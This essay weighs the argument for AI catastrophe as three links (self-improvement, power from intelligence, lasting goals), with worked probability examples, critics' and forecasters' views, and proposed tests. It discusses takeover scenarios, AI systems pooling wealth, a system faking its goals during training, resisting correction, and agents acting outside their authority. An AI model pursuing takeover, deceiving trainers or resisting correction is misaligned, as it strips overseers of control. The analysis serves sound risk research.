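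These warnings are compatible with Chen's results, because Chen and colleagues deliberately chose failures that have benchmarks and acknowledge that rare or unknown failures may not have any. They also expect alignment to improve more slowly than capability if serious failures appear only after an AI has worked for days, because each test would then take much longer. Salib's cautious AI would then have to wait longer, and developers who didn't want to wait would understand their models less and less.

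Conitzer objects to fully automating alignment research. The idea "seems a contradiction in terms" to him, because building the AI that does the research would be the last alignment work people did, and they would have to get it right without knowing what later systems would be like. He thinks relying on it would be a "Hail Mary", although better than nothing if self-improvement is going to start anyway. Keeping people involved may not help much if the AI's decisions are far beyond them, and he compares consulting them to asking a dog whether the family should move to Japan or Turkey.

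An AI deciding whether to build a successor would have to rely on the same kind of research. If it thought its goal had a 90% chance of surviving when the true figure was 20%, it would build the successor in the basic case above and cut its real chance of success from 0.3 to 0.16.

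## Does a catastrophe need all three links?

A catastrophe doesn't need all three links. Steady progress could produce very powerful AI without an intelligence explosion, and a system with bad goals may need to keep them only long enough to act on them once. Decisive power is harder to do without, but many systems of roughly human ability might have it collectively.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a forecaster thinks there is a 0.5 chance that AI progress compounds, as the self-improvement link claims. If it does, she gives the scaling link a 0.4 chance of holding. If both links hold, she sees a 0.6 chance that the resulting system has bad goals that last. Her estimate of the risk is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.12.

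New evidence that adds 0.1 to one of these numbers raises the product most if that number is the smallest. Raising scaling from 0.4 to 0.5 brings the product to 0.15, while adding 0.1 to compounding instead brings it to 0.144, and adding 0.1 to goals brings it to 0.14. Refuting any of the three links brings the product to zero.

But the forecaster has left out every other route to catastrophe. Suppose there is also a 0.1 risk if progress doesn't compound. That adds 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.05, for a total of 0.17. If a critic proves that progress can't compound, the total falls only to 0.10. The original 0.12 disappears, but the contribution from the other risk doubles from 0.05 to 0.10 because the forecaster is now certain that progress won't compound.

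Refuting a link lowers the total risk by the link's probability times the difference between the risk if the link holds and the risk if it doesn't. Here the risk is 0.24 if progress compounds (0.4 × 0.6) and 0.10 if it doesn't, so refuting that link lowers the total risk by 0.5 × 0.14, or 0.07. A second forecaster might agree with all of this but give compounding only a 0.1 chance.

| Chance that progress compounds | Total risk | Total risk after a refutation of compounding | Reduction |
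|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 0.1 | 0.114 | 0.10 | 0.014 |

The second forecaster considers self-improvement by far the weakest link, meaning the least probable. Yet completely refuting it would lower her estimate of the risk by little more than one percentage point, because nearly all of that risk comes from scenarios that don't require self-improvement.

The more widely an objection to another link applies, the more it lowers the total. If an objection to decisive power applies only to systems produced by an intelligence explosion, the first forecaster would still have the 0.05 from the other route. But most objections to decisive power, such as AI's need for human workers, apply equally to AI that arrives slowly, so they would reduce both parts of her estimate.

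### Too many stages, or too many routes

Multiplying probabilities can make almost anything look unlikely. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave each a 50% chance, and arrived at about 2%. By the following March, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's method implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put his chance at 74%. Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, uses this case to argue that splitting a claim into stages tends to make the estimate too low.

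Yudkowsky blames three mistakes. One is forgetting that the probability of each stage must assume that all the earlier stages succeeded. For example, someone might doubt the scaling link because laboratories will run short of computing power for experiments. But if progress has already compounded, that shortage evidently didn't stop it, so the doubt should shrink. Yudkowsky thinks people adjust too little even when they know the rule, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than being surprised.

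Another mistake is to ignore alternative routes, as the first forecaster did before she added the 0.1. The last is to prefer middling probabilities. The scaling link, for example, contains claims about how far capability rises, how fast, and how much power it gives. If the forecaster splits the link into these parts and gives each 0.6, its probability drops from 0.4 to about 0.22, and the risk from an explosion drops from 0.12 to about 0.065, although she has learned nothing new about AI. To get back to 0.4, she would have to give each part about 0.74. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* warns that people who have read about overconfidence are especially likely to make this mistake, since high probabilities sound overconfident to them.

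Multiplying the probabilities of stages is not in itself a fallacy. A reader who had taken part in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that its top forecasters used the method all the time. Others objected that calling it a fallacy lets a critic dismiss an estimate without finding an error in it. That objection is fair, and it matters here because Joe Carlsmith's well-known estimate of AI risk also multiplies the probabilities of stages. A critic of such an estimate should say which number is too low.

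A forecaster who multiplies a long list of overly cautious guesses will rate the whole argument too low, but one who judges it by feel will probably rate it too high. Daniel Kahneman wrote in 1974, in a passage that Farnam Street quotes, that people overestimate the chance that several events will all happen and underestimate the chance that at least one will. They start from the probability of a single event and don't adjust far enough.

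Adding up routes can also mislead. The Effective Altruism Forum user TFD describes a reverse version of Yudkowsky's fallacy in *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*. Suppose eight routes to catastrophe each have a 2% chance, and no two can happen together. The total is 16%. Someone who gives each route 5%, which still seems modest, gets 40%. TFD adds that people rarely write the numbers down. They just call the case "disjunctive", meaning that any one of several routes would be enough, and leave the listener to overestimate the total.

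The worked example's figure of 0.1 for the risk without compounding is open to the same doubt. If it were only 0.03, the forecaster's total would be 0.135, and refuting compounding would cut that total by more than three quarters. So a defender who replies that catastrophe doesn't need an intelligence explosion still has to show that the other routes are likely enough to matter.

### Steady progress without an explosion

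The main reason to think a catastrophe doesn't need the self-improvement link is the pace of AI progress so far. *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (BetaKit, 2026) reports on a lecture Christiano gave in Toronto in November 2026. Extrapolating from progress since 2018, he said that in four years there could be billions of AI systems that outperform the best humans at everything and think much faster. He presented recursive self-improvement as something that could speed this up. In an interview that month, quoted at length in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Zvi, 2026), he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. If Christiano is right about the longer trend, the failure of the self-improvement link would mainly change when such systems arrive.

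Christiano's own estimates suggest that he worries about more than compounding. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that he raised the probability of sustained acceleration from 50% to about two thirds in two months. In September he had put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control within a year at 4%. If that risk had come entirely from acceleration and nothing else had changed, it would have risen to about 5.3%. By November he was describing the one-year risk as closer to 10% than to 1%. Most of the increase must therefore come from something else, perhaps that he now expects any acceleration to come sooner. This inference is rough because he calls such numbers subjective and may not have meant exactly the same outcome both times.

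Smith goes further on Noahpinion and doubts that the debate about explosions is very useful. He argues that if AI can reach a threshold at which it explodes, slowing progress by half would only delay the explosion, for example from 2028 to 2030 or from 2032 to 2037. Preventing it would take a complete halt, which he considers impossible. He also argues that alignment research couldn't keep up during the explosion, and the AI would end up deciding its own alignment. He adds that it isn't obvious why an explosion would be more dangerous than the rapid progress we already have.

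This last claim is hard to reconcile with the rest of his argument. Smith accepts that slowing AI down might let alignment research catch up if progress is steady. An explosion would take away that way of reducing the danger, so it is more dangerous than steady progress. He also undervalues a delay of two to five years, which could be worth a lot depending on how people use it. Christiano wants to slow down now so that laboratories and governments can build the security and oversight they would need to stop later (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*).

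Smith is right, though, that refuting the intelligence explosion leaves most of the problem in place. Salib, who wrote a paper against self-improvement, agrees that it is "not a necessary condition for doom", because people might build a dangerous superintelligence without help from AI. Salib concludes that if an explosion is unlikely, regulators should pay more attention to the other routes. None of the 2026 incidents in which AI agents acted outside their authority required an explosion, although Christiano describes the harm from them as "very small-scale" in BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*.

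#### What people would do with the extra time

If the self-improvement link fails, the clearest benefit is more warning time. In a slower takeoff, researchers can experiment on systems that come before the dangerous ones, and outsiders have longer to notice an unsafe project and take control of it. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that time during a takeoff is worth more than time before it, and so favors an early but gradual takeoff even though this leaves less time beforehand.

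More time doesn't guarantee more caution. *how do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* considers slow takeoff safer on the whole but lists several ways in which it could go wrong. Every year without a disaster makes people who warn of one look more alarmist. A society that depends on AI will be reluctant to scale it back. And researchers may take each small step without checking it carefully, because the last one did no harm. If a laboratory reaches superhuman AI in 50 steps, each with an independent 1% chance of catastrophe, the total risk is about 40%, which could easily be worse than that of one large leap. (These numbers are invented too.)

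The warning also comes during great upheaval. Christiano pointed out in 2018 that a slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact on the world sooner, though Yudkowsky considered that phrasing disingenuous. If AI has already caused mass unemployment, governments may have little attention left for a risk that hasn't materialised.

A slower path also lets more actors get involved. Christiano worries that if a laboratory built a very powerful model and held it back for safety reasons, someone might steal the model or the methods for making it. Zvi adds that the laboratory would then be in a close race with a less careful rival, and could not stop without letting that rival get ahead. Without good security, extra time can make a dangerous model harder to control.

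### Many systems of about human ability

A takeover seems to require only one of the scaling link's claims, the one about decisive power. Christiano defines an AI takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals and deciding what happens on Earth, while a person who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as one person trying to stop the US military. That definition doesn't require any single system to be much smarter than a person.

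AI systems only slightly more intelligent than humans might be able to cause a catastrophe if, as Grace suggests, such minds could find highly destructive ideas. She attributes a gradual takeover to far greater intelligence, but a smaller advantage could have the same effect if it lasted. Suppose that AI systems with their own goals control 1% of the world's wealth, and that the ratio of their wealth to everyone else's grows by 30% a year. They would control more than half after 18 years, even if each of them were no better at business than a good human manager.

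This only happens if the systems, and not their owners, decide how to use the money, and if the systems act together. If a thousand systems have different goals, they are rivals for the same resources, and people may be able to play them off against one another. The number of actors therefore matters much more without the claim of vast superiority, because a system near the human level needs allies to take over, while an overwhelmingly superior one could do it alone.

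Having many systems brings dangers for people as well as advantages. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* points out that a well-behaved superhuman AI may not stop others from building a dangerous one. If it respects human independence and scientific curiosity, it might leave other projects alone, and each new project would be another chance to make a fatal mistake. At best, the well-behaved systems could help to defend people or bargain on their behalf.

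People could also lose control to systems that aren't trying to take it. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that AI doesn't have to surpass humans in every field to create a serious control problem. Fairly limited systems may be enough if institutions use them widely and connect them to important decisions. Control depends on whether people can still assess the systems, notice a dangerous process and intervene in time. Growing capability doesn't necessarily mean losing control, because existing safeguards may be more than adequate.

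This kind of catastrophe leaves the most opportunities to correct mistakes. Delegating decisions to AI permanently disempowers people only if they can never again overrule the systems, replace them or change the institutions that rely on them. But people might not notice when they lose these options. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, expects them to gradually lose the ability to change course, with no single moment when somebody makes that decision. If no year looks worse than the one before, even decades of warning may not help much.

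### Goals that drift

Goal drift can weaken good goals as well as bad ones. Zvi expects that if AI took over AI research, the results would probably become increasingly misaligned over successive development cycles.

Whether drift helps or harms depends on how often it turns good goals bad and how often it does the reverse. Suppose that in each new generation, good goals have a 10% chance of becoming bad and bad goals have a 2% chance of becoming good. (These rates are invented.)

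| Generations | Chance of good goals if the first system's were good | Chance of good goals if the first system's were bad |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 2% |
| 5 | 61% | 8% |
| 10 | 40% | 12% |
| 20 | 23% | 15% |

After 20 generations, it hardly matters whether the developers aligned the first system, and the goals are probably bad either way. On these numbers, a critic who shows that goals drift would refute goal stability but make the overall argument more worrying for anyone who expected early alignment to succeed.

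Grace doubts the table's assumption that good goals are a small target, which random changes miss more often than they hit. She argues that people's values also differ, so there must be a range of acceptable goals, and that training on human examples might reliably produce a system within that range, much as AI learned to draw human faces that rarely lack a nose. If she is right, ordinary drift might do little damage. She makes an exception for a system that pretends during training to have the intended goals, because its real goals could be almost anything.

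Whether an AI's goals can be corrected matters more than whether they drift. Suppose developers can find and repair bad goals, so that the chance of going from bad to good rises from 2% to 50% per generation. In the long run the goals would then be good about 83% of the time, even if good goals still went bad at the same 10% rate. So the argument needs the claim that goals resist correction much more than it needs the claim that they survive improvement. An AI with bad goals would usually give people another chance if it accepted correction, but not if it fought off every correction, even if its goals drifted.

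Repairs have to come before a system does irreversible harm, and a system powerful enough to do that doesn't need goals that last even two generations. A failure of goal stability therefore adds the most safety when AI progresses slowly and people check each generation before building the next.

A system might also have no strong goals. Grace describes AI that behaves like someone trying to make Walmart profitable. It plans ahead and predicts what competitors will do, but it doesn't look for every possible way to increase profits, so it has no reason to take control of the world. This would be a much better objection to the argument for a deliberate takeover than goal drift is, because it removes the motive. People could still use such systems to make biological weapons, or hand over so many decisions to them that people could no longer regain control.

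## Which link do critics and defenders think is weakest?

Critics most often attack the self-improvement link, but few of them say it is weaker than the other two. Some defenders make a case that doesn't depend on it. Hardly anyone on either side singles out goal stability.

Only a few authors rank the steps. For the rest, the best clue is which step they discuss most, but that can mislead. An economist may write about growth because it is his subject, and a critic may attack the intelligence explosion because it is the most famous part of the argument.

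| Who | Link they attack or concede | Sense of "weakest" | Whose ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | Attacks self-improvement, and asks why intelligence would bring great power | Least evidence | Inferred: he calls sustained growth unlikely but doesn't compare the links |
| Chollet | Attacks self-improvement | Least probable | Inferred from the subject of his essay |
| Hanson | Attacks self-improvement by a single project, and a sudden jump | Least probable | Inferred from his debates with Yudkowsky |
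| Naam | Doubts that AI is close to doing the research that self-improvement requires | Least evidence | Inferred from his essays |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Attack scaling, especially the step from intelligence to power | Least probable, and most damaging if it fails | Largely their own |
| Salib | Attacks self-improvement by an AI that wants to keep its goals | Least probable | His own view of this link, without a full ranking |
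| Grace | Attacks scaling and the claim that goals will be bad, and treats an explosion as optional | Least evidence | Inferred from the length of her lists |
| Williams | Concedes the direction of self-improvement and scaling, but doubts their speed and size | Least probable in the fast version | His own, but he doesn't rank the links |
| Christiano | Argued against a sudden jump, and now thinks sustained acceleration probable | Least probable | His own view of the jump, without a full ranking |
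| Yudkowsky and Soares | Defend the argument | None | They name no weakest link |

Salib's case even depends on goal stability, because an AI that didn't mind losing its goals would have no reason to avoid improving itself. Critics gain little by refuting goal stability, since good goals can drift as well as bad ones. So their silence about it is weak evidence that they find it convincing.

### What the critics of self-improvement conclude

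According to *Summary*, an Effective Altruism Forum digest of his paper, Thorstad thinks people should worry less about AI catastrophe insofar as their worry comes from Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's argument or a similar one. This leaves open how much of the risk depends on an intelligence explosion. He also challenges the scaling link, asking why anyone should attribute "impressive and godlike powers" to systems far more intelligent than the average person, but he gives much more space to growth through self-improvement.

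A reader of the digest asked why the growth would have to last, when a few days of it might be enough. The reply was that a short burst would resemble the growth of world population between 1800 and 2000, which was impressive but hardly a complete break in history. That is a fair defence of Thorstad's choice to target the singularity hypothesis. It is a weaker answer to someone who fears a takeover, because growth could stop soon after AI became able to overpower people and the damage would be the same.

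The evidence for Hanson's view comes mostly from his debates. His 2008 debate with Yudkowsky centred on whether generally intelligent systems could improve their own capabilities, and they returned to the subject in 2011. In a 2023 blog post, *AI Risk, Again*, Hanson also objected that the feared scenario requires an AI's goals to change radically as it grows. He was considering a system that starts out roughly aligned, for which goal stability would make catastrophe less likely.

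Naam's essay *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares well-known forecasts with records of how people use AI inside OpenAI and Google. Between June and October, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than the *AI 2027* scenario or an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. He thinks the gap between forecasts and reality is widening, partly because benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark.

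This is mainly an objection to claim 1 in the argument, that AI can do AI research as well as people can. If Naam is right, the fully automated loop will start later than forecasters expect, but his data provide little evidence about whether progress would compound once the loop started. He also uses little or no data from Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration.

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, rejects every step of the argument. He calls the intelligence explosion the foundational premise and says that nobody has observed one in the sixty years since Good described it. He reports that annual spending on AI research rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025. Over roughly the same period, the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6.

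The MMLU figures are weak evidence because scores cannot exceed 100%, so gains have to shrink as models approach that limit. El Louadi also found no acceleration in the record up to November 2025, but METR's assessment a year later counts against that claim. He is right that nobody has observed a sustained explosion, but anyone who waited to see one before taking the risk seriously would get the evidence too late to use it.

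### Critics who concentrate on power

Narayanan and Kapoor come closest to saying that the whole argument depends on the scaling link. If greater intelligence doesn't bring control over the world, how fast AI improves itself matters much less.

Grace presents her objections as gaps in the case and says she may think some can probably be filled. Her longest list concerns whether superhuman AI could overpower humanity. She also doubts that AI would have a motive to do so, because a system may care only about the near future. For example, someone who mainly wants to win their current timed chess game shouldn't spend the time gathering resources to play better chess in future. Such a system would also have little reason to protect its goals from next year's update, so her point bears on goal stability, though she doesn't present it that way.

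A more formal attempt to locate the weak step comes from Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*. Luuk works in research at the drug company Pfizer. He breaks a fast takeover into these conditions:

1. A superintelligent system exists.
2. It already has the knowledge it needs, or lacks some of it.
3. If it lacks knowledge, it gets it quickly.
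4. It quickly turns its knowledge into control over important things in the world.
5. Its knowledge and control together are enough for a catastrophe.
6. It soon misuses them.

Luuk writes that disagreements about fast takeoff are about which link is implausible. He suggests the third and fourth conditions, and grants the sixth for the sake of argument.

His reason is that intelligence helps a researcher choose what to test but doesn't shorten the test. Suppose one idea in ten is productive. A human researcher spots a productive idea 10% of the time and otherwise picks at random, so 19% of the researcher's tests succeed (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1). An AI that spots one 90% of the time succeeds in 91% of its tests, so it makes discoveries about 4.8 times as fast. If productive ideas become rarer, its advantage grows towards nine times but never exceeds that.

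The ceiling depends entirely on the assumption that people spot productive ideas 10% of the time. Nobody has measured the true rate, and if it is only 1%, the ceiling rises to 90. Luuk also accepts that tests run much faster when they happen entirely inside computers, so his argument is less reassuring about cyberattacks.

### Does the 2025 book need an intelligence explosion?

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. El Louadi reads the book as relying on the same argument he finds in Good and Bostrom, in which an intelligence explosion leads to superintelligence and then to lethal misalignment.

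Self-improvement is more central to Yudkowsky's earlier work than to the 2025 book. In 2013 Yudkowsky identified the returns from putting cognitive gains back into cognition as the key issue in Good's intelligence explosion thesis. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues instead that developers grow an AI through training and can't choose the goals it ends up with, and that a system far more capable than humanity would win any conflict. Neither claim requires the AI to have designed itself. In the book's takeover story, an AI called Sable first pulls ahead when its developers run it on an enormous number of chips with a new technique.

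An intelligence explosion is one way to reach the superintelligence the book warns about. The book predicts that AI will become able to improve AI, but its main argument would still apply if people built the dangerous system themselves.

Several reviewers still thought the book's argument needed some kind of sudden leap in AI capability. Clara Collier, in the magazine *Asterisk*, objected that the book contains little about an intelligence explosion, although its claim that humanity gets only one try seems to depend on a sudden change. The philosopher William MacAskill also criticised the assumption of a sudden leap, and thought the argument that AIs would develop bad goals relied too heavily on an analogy with evolution. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, was more sympathetic but found the takeover story unconvincing, partly because the new technique suddenly makes Sable so much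 more capable.

Yudkowsky and Soares have a partial answer to Collier. Even if progress is smooth, there will be a first system that could defeat humanity, and nobody can fully test for that encounter in advance. But if the systems just before it are almost as capable and behave similarly, developers can learn a great deal from them. The book's claim that there is only one try therefore depends on either a jump in capability or a reason why lessons from weaker systems would stop applying. Soares's "sharp left turn" is meant to supply both.

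These reviewers mostly questioned whether the change would be sudden, which is part of the scaling link, and whether an AI's goals would be bad, which is a separate premise.

### Carlsmith's probabilities

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave the best-known breakdown of the risk in a 2021 report on power-seeking AI. He assigned a probability to each of six claims about the period up to 2070, assuming that the earlier claims were true. The right-hand column compares his claims with the three links.

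| Carlsmith's claim, in brief | Probability | Related link |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can afford to build AI that plans, understands power and beats the best humans at important tasks | 65% | Part of scaling |
| They have strong reasons to build it and use it | 80% | None |
| Avoiding unintended power-seeking is much harder than building a system that merely looks good enough to use | 40% | None (this concerns bad goals) |
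| Some systems in use seek power and do more than a trillion dollars' worth of damage | 65% | Part of scaling |
| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has lost power for good | 40% | Scaling, and the resistance to correction in goal stability |
| That outcome counts as an existential catastrophe | 95% | None |

The product is about 5%. In 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

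Carlsmith's argument doesn't include the self-improvement link, though an intelligence explosion could raise several of his probability estimates. It also doesn't require a system's goals to survive its improvement. It does require the systems to keep power while people try to take it back, which partly overlaps with resistance to correction.

His lowest figures, at 40%, are for the difficulty of avoiding bad goals and for the complete loss of human power. This ranking is based on his own probability estimates, and it can't be used to compare scaling with self-improvement because his list doesn't include self-improvement.

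Readers can't tell from Carlsmith's revised total which claim he had come to find more likely, or whether he now has more faith in the scaling link. Raising both of the 40% figures to 56% would bring the total to about 10%, but so would raising just one of them to 78%.

### What other researchers and forecasters think

#### Laboratories and universities

The most detailed evidence on AI researchers' reasons comes from the interviews in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies and nine were at universities. The others worked elsewhere in industry or for nonprofits.

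Only two researchers clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. But in 16 of the 25 interviews, researchers doubted that growth would be explosive because of technical limits. Computing power came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in five. Fifteen researchers distinguished between carrying out research and having good ideas for it, and they often expected the ideas to be harder to automate.

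Twenty of the 25 also named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. So at least 11 people expressed some doubt about explosive growth but still saw automation as a serious risk. This may be because many worried that AI progress could outpace people's ability to understand or regulate it, a concern that came up in 17 interviews. Fast but steady progress could also cause that problem.

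Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while those at universities more often expected obstacles that would require new ideas. Company researchers said they were confident because they had watched earlier objections fail. Some academics described a culture that rewards criticism, and one said that a researcher who raised the subject might seem "a bit of a crackpot". The companies' confidence may also have less flattering explanations, since people who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to take jobs there, and companies that depend on investors have a reason to exaggerate.

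It is hard to say which group has better judgement. Company researchers see unreleased systems, which helps them judge whether AI can do research. They have less of an advantage in judging whether gains would keep compounding, because nobody has seen that happen.

The split also comes from interviews with only 25 people. Ten came through recommendations and professional contacts, and the others had written papers or attended workshops on related subjects. Researchers who found the idea silly may have been less willing to spend an hour discussing it. Field and colleagues don't claim to have found a consensus. Their main questions were about self-improvement and its risks, so the interviews can't be used to rank self-improvement against the other links.

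#### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts has asked much larger samples about a version of the explosion argument, which holds that once AI does nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. Its 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents who had published at leading AI conferences, some of whom were asked about this argument. Slightly more than half of those who answered gave the argument a roughly even or better chance of being broadly correct. The 2016 and 2022 surveys had similar results.

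The researchers are divided on self-improvement. But the question was about technological progress in general, so someone could answer no because factories and clinical trials are slow and still expect AI software to improve explosively.

Another question in the 2022 survey came closer to the scaling link. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years of reaching human level, and a 60% chance within thirty years. Many AI researchers apparently expect machines to far surpass people but doubt that it will happen quickly.

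#### Worried forecasters and sceptics

To find out why people disagree so strongly about AI risk, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about it and 11 sceptics, most of whom were superforecasters (*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024). The two groups spent eight weeks in 2023 reading and discussing each other's reasons.

Neither group changed its forecast much. The worried group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. Yet both groups gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI could cheaply outperform people at nearly all economically valuable tasks. They were also fairly close on very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, with medians of 40% and 30%.

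The sceptics expected change to be slower and people to have more chances to respond. Their low estimates evidently didn't depend on a belief that AI would stay below the human level. Much of their disagreement is therefore about the scaling link, specifically its claims about speed and decisive power. This is a useful case study, but the sample is too small to show reliably how common each view is.

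### What changed after METR's report?

METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026 changed many forecasts of when AI will take over AI research. The largest published changes came from the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*. The group had said in its previous update that its timelines were only slightly shorter than before.

Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They define this roughly as the point when a company would rather lose all its human researchers than all its AI ones. Lifland's previous median was about 2030, and Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had put the chance of reaching that point before 2029 at 50%.

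They explain that METR's figures, taken at face value, put the speed-up from AI five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had also expected less, predicting a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Zvi changed his forecasts only slightly, because he thought the companies' statements had already pointed to something like METR's result. The Swedish mathematical statistician Häggström (2026) wrote in *Timelines are getting crazy short* that "monumentally transformative things" might well happen within months instead of years.

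The new forecasts are mostly about when AI will be able to do the research, which is claim 1 in the argument. In the title of its update, the AI Futures Project also predicts an intelligence explosion in 2027, but someone could accept Lifland's new date and still expect the self-improvement loop to run into a shortage of computing power.

Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that even most people worried about extreme risks think those risks are more likely in a few years than in a few months. It also quotes a sceptic who thought METR's heavily redacted report was "missing too much".

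#### A disagreement with numbers

In late November, Patel (2026) interviewed Kokotajlo, a defender of the argument, and Ege Erdil, a sceptic and researcher at Google DeepMind, for *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil gives a 10–20% chance that a software feedback loop will run for many orders of magnitude within the next three years, while Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Erdil says this is probably their biggest disagreement, so by his account self-improvement is the least probable link.

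The two agree that the gap between their estimates isn't huge and that the world needs a plan either way. That seems reasonable for deciding whether to prepare, since a 10–20% chance of something so dangerous is already high. The gap matters more for deciding what to give up. A pause that would be justified at 50% might not be at 10%, and Erdil thinks it is too early to pause.

They also disagreed about how well future AI systems would treat people, and about how reassuring it is that today's systems mostly seem nice. They discussed whether AI would become less nice as it grew more powerful. This is one of the few recent exchanges in which goal stability is a central issue. Patel describes these future systems as outnumbering people and far exceeding their cognitive power, and he doesn't list that as a point of disagreement.

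#### Did anyone change their mind about the other links?

The changes forecasters announced in November were about the timing and likelihood of rapid AI progress. They didn't present METR's report as new evidence that intelligence brings decisive power or that bad goals last, and the report contained little evidence for either claim.

In remarks that Mother Jones quotes, Ajeya Cotra says that if a feedback loop ran, she would expect the resulting systems to be able to "very easily overpower human civilization in a conflict". She doesn't say that METR's findings made her more confident of this.

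Christiano's position is similar. Patel (2026) reports in *Paul Christiano* that Christiano thinks no single current approach to alignment has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. Zvi thinks Christiano's picture of the world has changed mainly in its timing, and adds that Christiano sees a 50% chance of disaster if developers press ahead as fast as they can.

An earlier date can raise the risk even if nobody changes their view of the other links. Developers who expected to have until 2030 to work out how to correct a system's goals may have only until 2027, and governments have less time to protect the things an AI would need to control.

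Williams, writing after METR's report, still sides with the sceptics. But he admits that he knows of no conclusive argument against people who expect superintelligence soon, and that they have a better forecasting record than many critics. In a 2022 tournament, for example, superforecasters gave only a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so in July 2025. That record is a reason to distrust confident predictions that AI will soon stop improving. It is much weaker evidence about power or goals, where there have been few comparable predictions to score.

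## What evidence would show which objection is right?

Evidence can show which objection is right only if one side considers it more likely than the other does. Much of the evidence people quote in this debate doesn't meet that condition. For example, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for the share of its approved code written by AI, which rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Defenders of the self-improvement step expected something like this, but a critic who thinks the gains will fade has no reason to be surprised by it either.

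Suppose the measured pace of AI progress doesn't rise over the next two generations of models. To use invented numbers, say this has a 20% chance of happening if gains from self-improvement compound, because noisy data could hide a rise, and a 60% chance if they fade. Someone who began with even odds should then give compounding a chance of 0.2/(0.2 + 0.6), or 25%. If the measured pace does rise, the two probabilities are 80% and 40%, and the chance of compounding goes up to 67%. A result equally likely in both cases would leave it at 50%.

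People who start far apart will need several results before they agree:

| Chance of compounding beforehand | After one result with no rise | After one rise | After three rises in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 67% | 89% |
| 15% | 6% | 26% | 59% |

The lower row roughly represents Erdil's view. Three consecutive rises should persuade even him that compounding is more likely than not, provided the results are independent. If one faulty benchmark produced all three, they are little more evidence than a single rise would be.

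The two sides also need to agree beforehand on what a result would mean, since a finding can't settle the dispute if each side counts it in its own favour. Ho and Whitfill wrote in 2025 that they might consider an intelligence explosion less likely if most software progress came from better data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that it might, and so does Patel and Han's comparison of training texts with model designs. But Patel thinks the importance of data makes automation more promising, because AI could improve the data.

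Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* is a better example, because it names in advance a finding that would radically shorten its author's forecasts. The finding is a fourfold productivity gain, meaning that AI helps Anthropic as much as if its technical staff did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. The author thought this very unlikely. An employee who answers a quick poll about productivity may mean something much weaker.

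### Tests for each link

| Link and test | Expected if the link holds | Expected if the objection is right | Who could run it | Known now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement: track progress over several model generations while computing power grows at a steady rate | The pace rises again and again | The pace rises once, then levels off or falls back | AI companies, with outside evaluators | One rise at Anthropic, to about twice the old pace |
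| Self-improvement: give researchers randomly chosen amounts of computing power | Teams with very little still make good progress | Progress nearly stops without computing power | AI companies; universities on a small scale | Company records give opposite answers |
| Scaling: train models on checkable tasks, then test their research judgement | Judgement improves as well | Judgement hardly changes | AI companies and independent testers | Mixed results |
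| Scaling: track results outside software | Other fields soon speed up | Only software and mathematics speed up | Economists and governments | AI persuades better than experts in experiments, with little visible effect elsewhere |
| Goal stability: measure a model's goals, let it help to train its successor, then measure the successor's | The successor shares the goals more often than a comparison model does | It shares them no more often | AI companies; outside researchers with small models | Experiments on drift left the network unchanged |

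### Does the pace keep rising?

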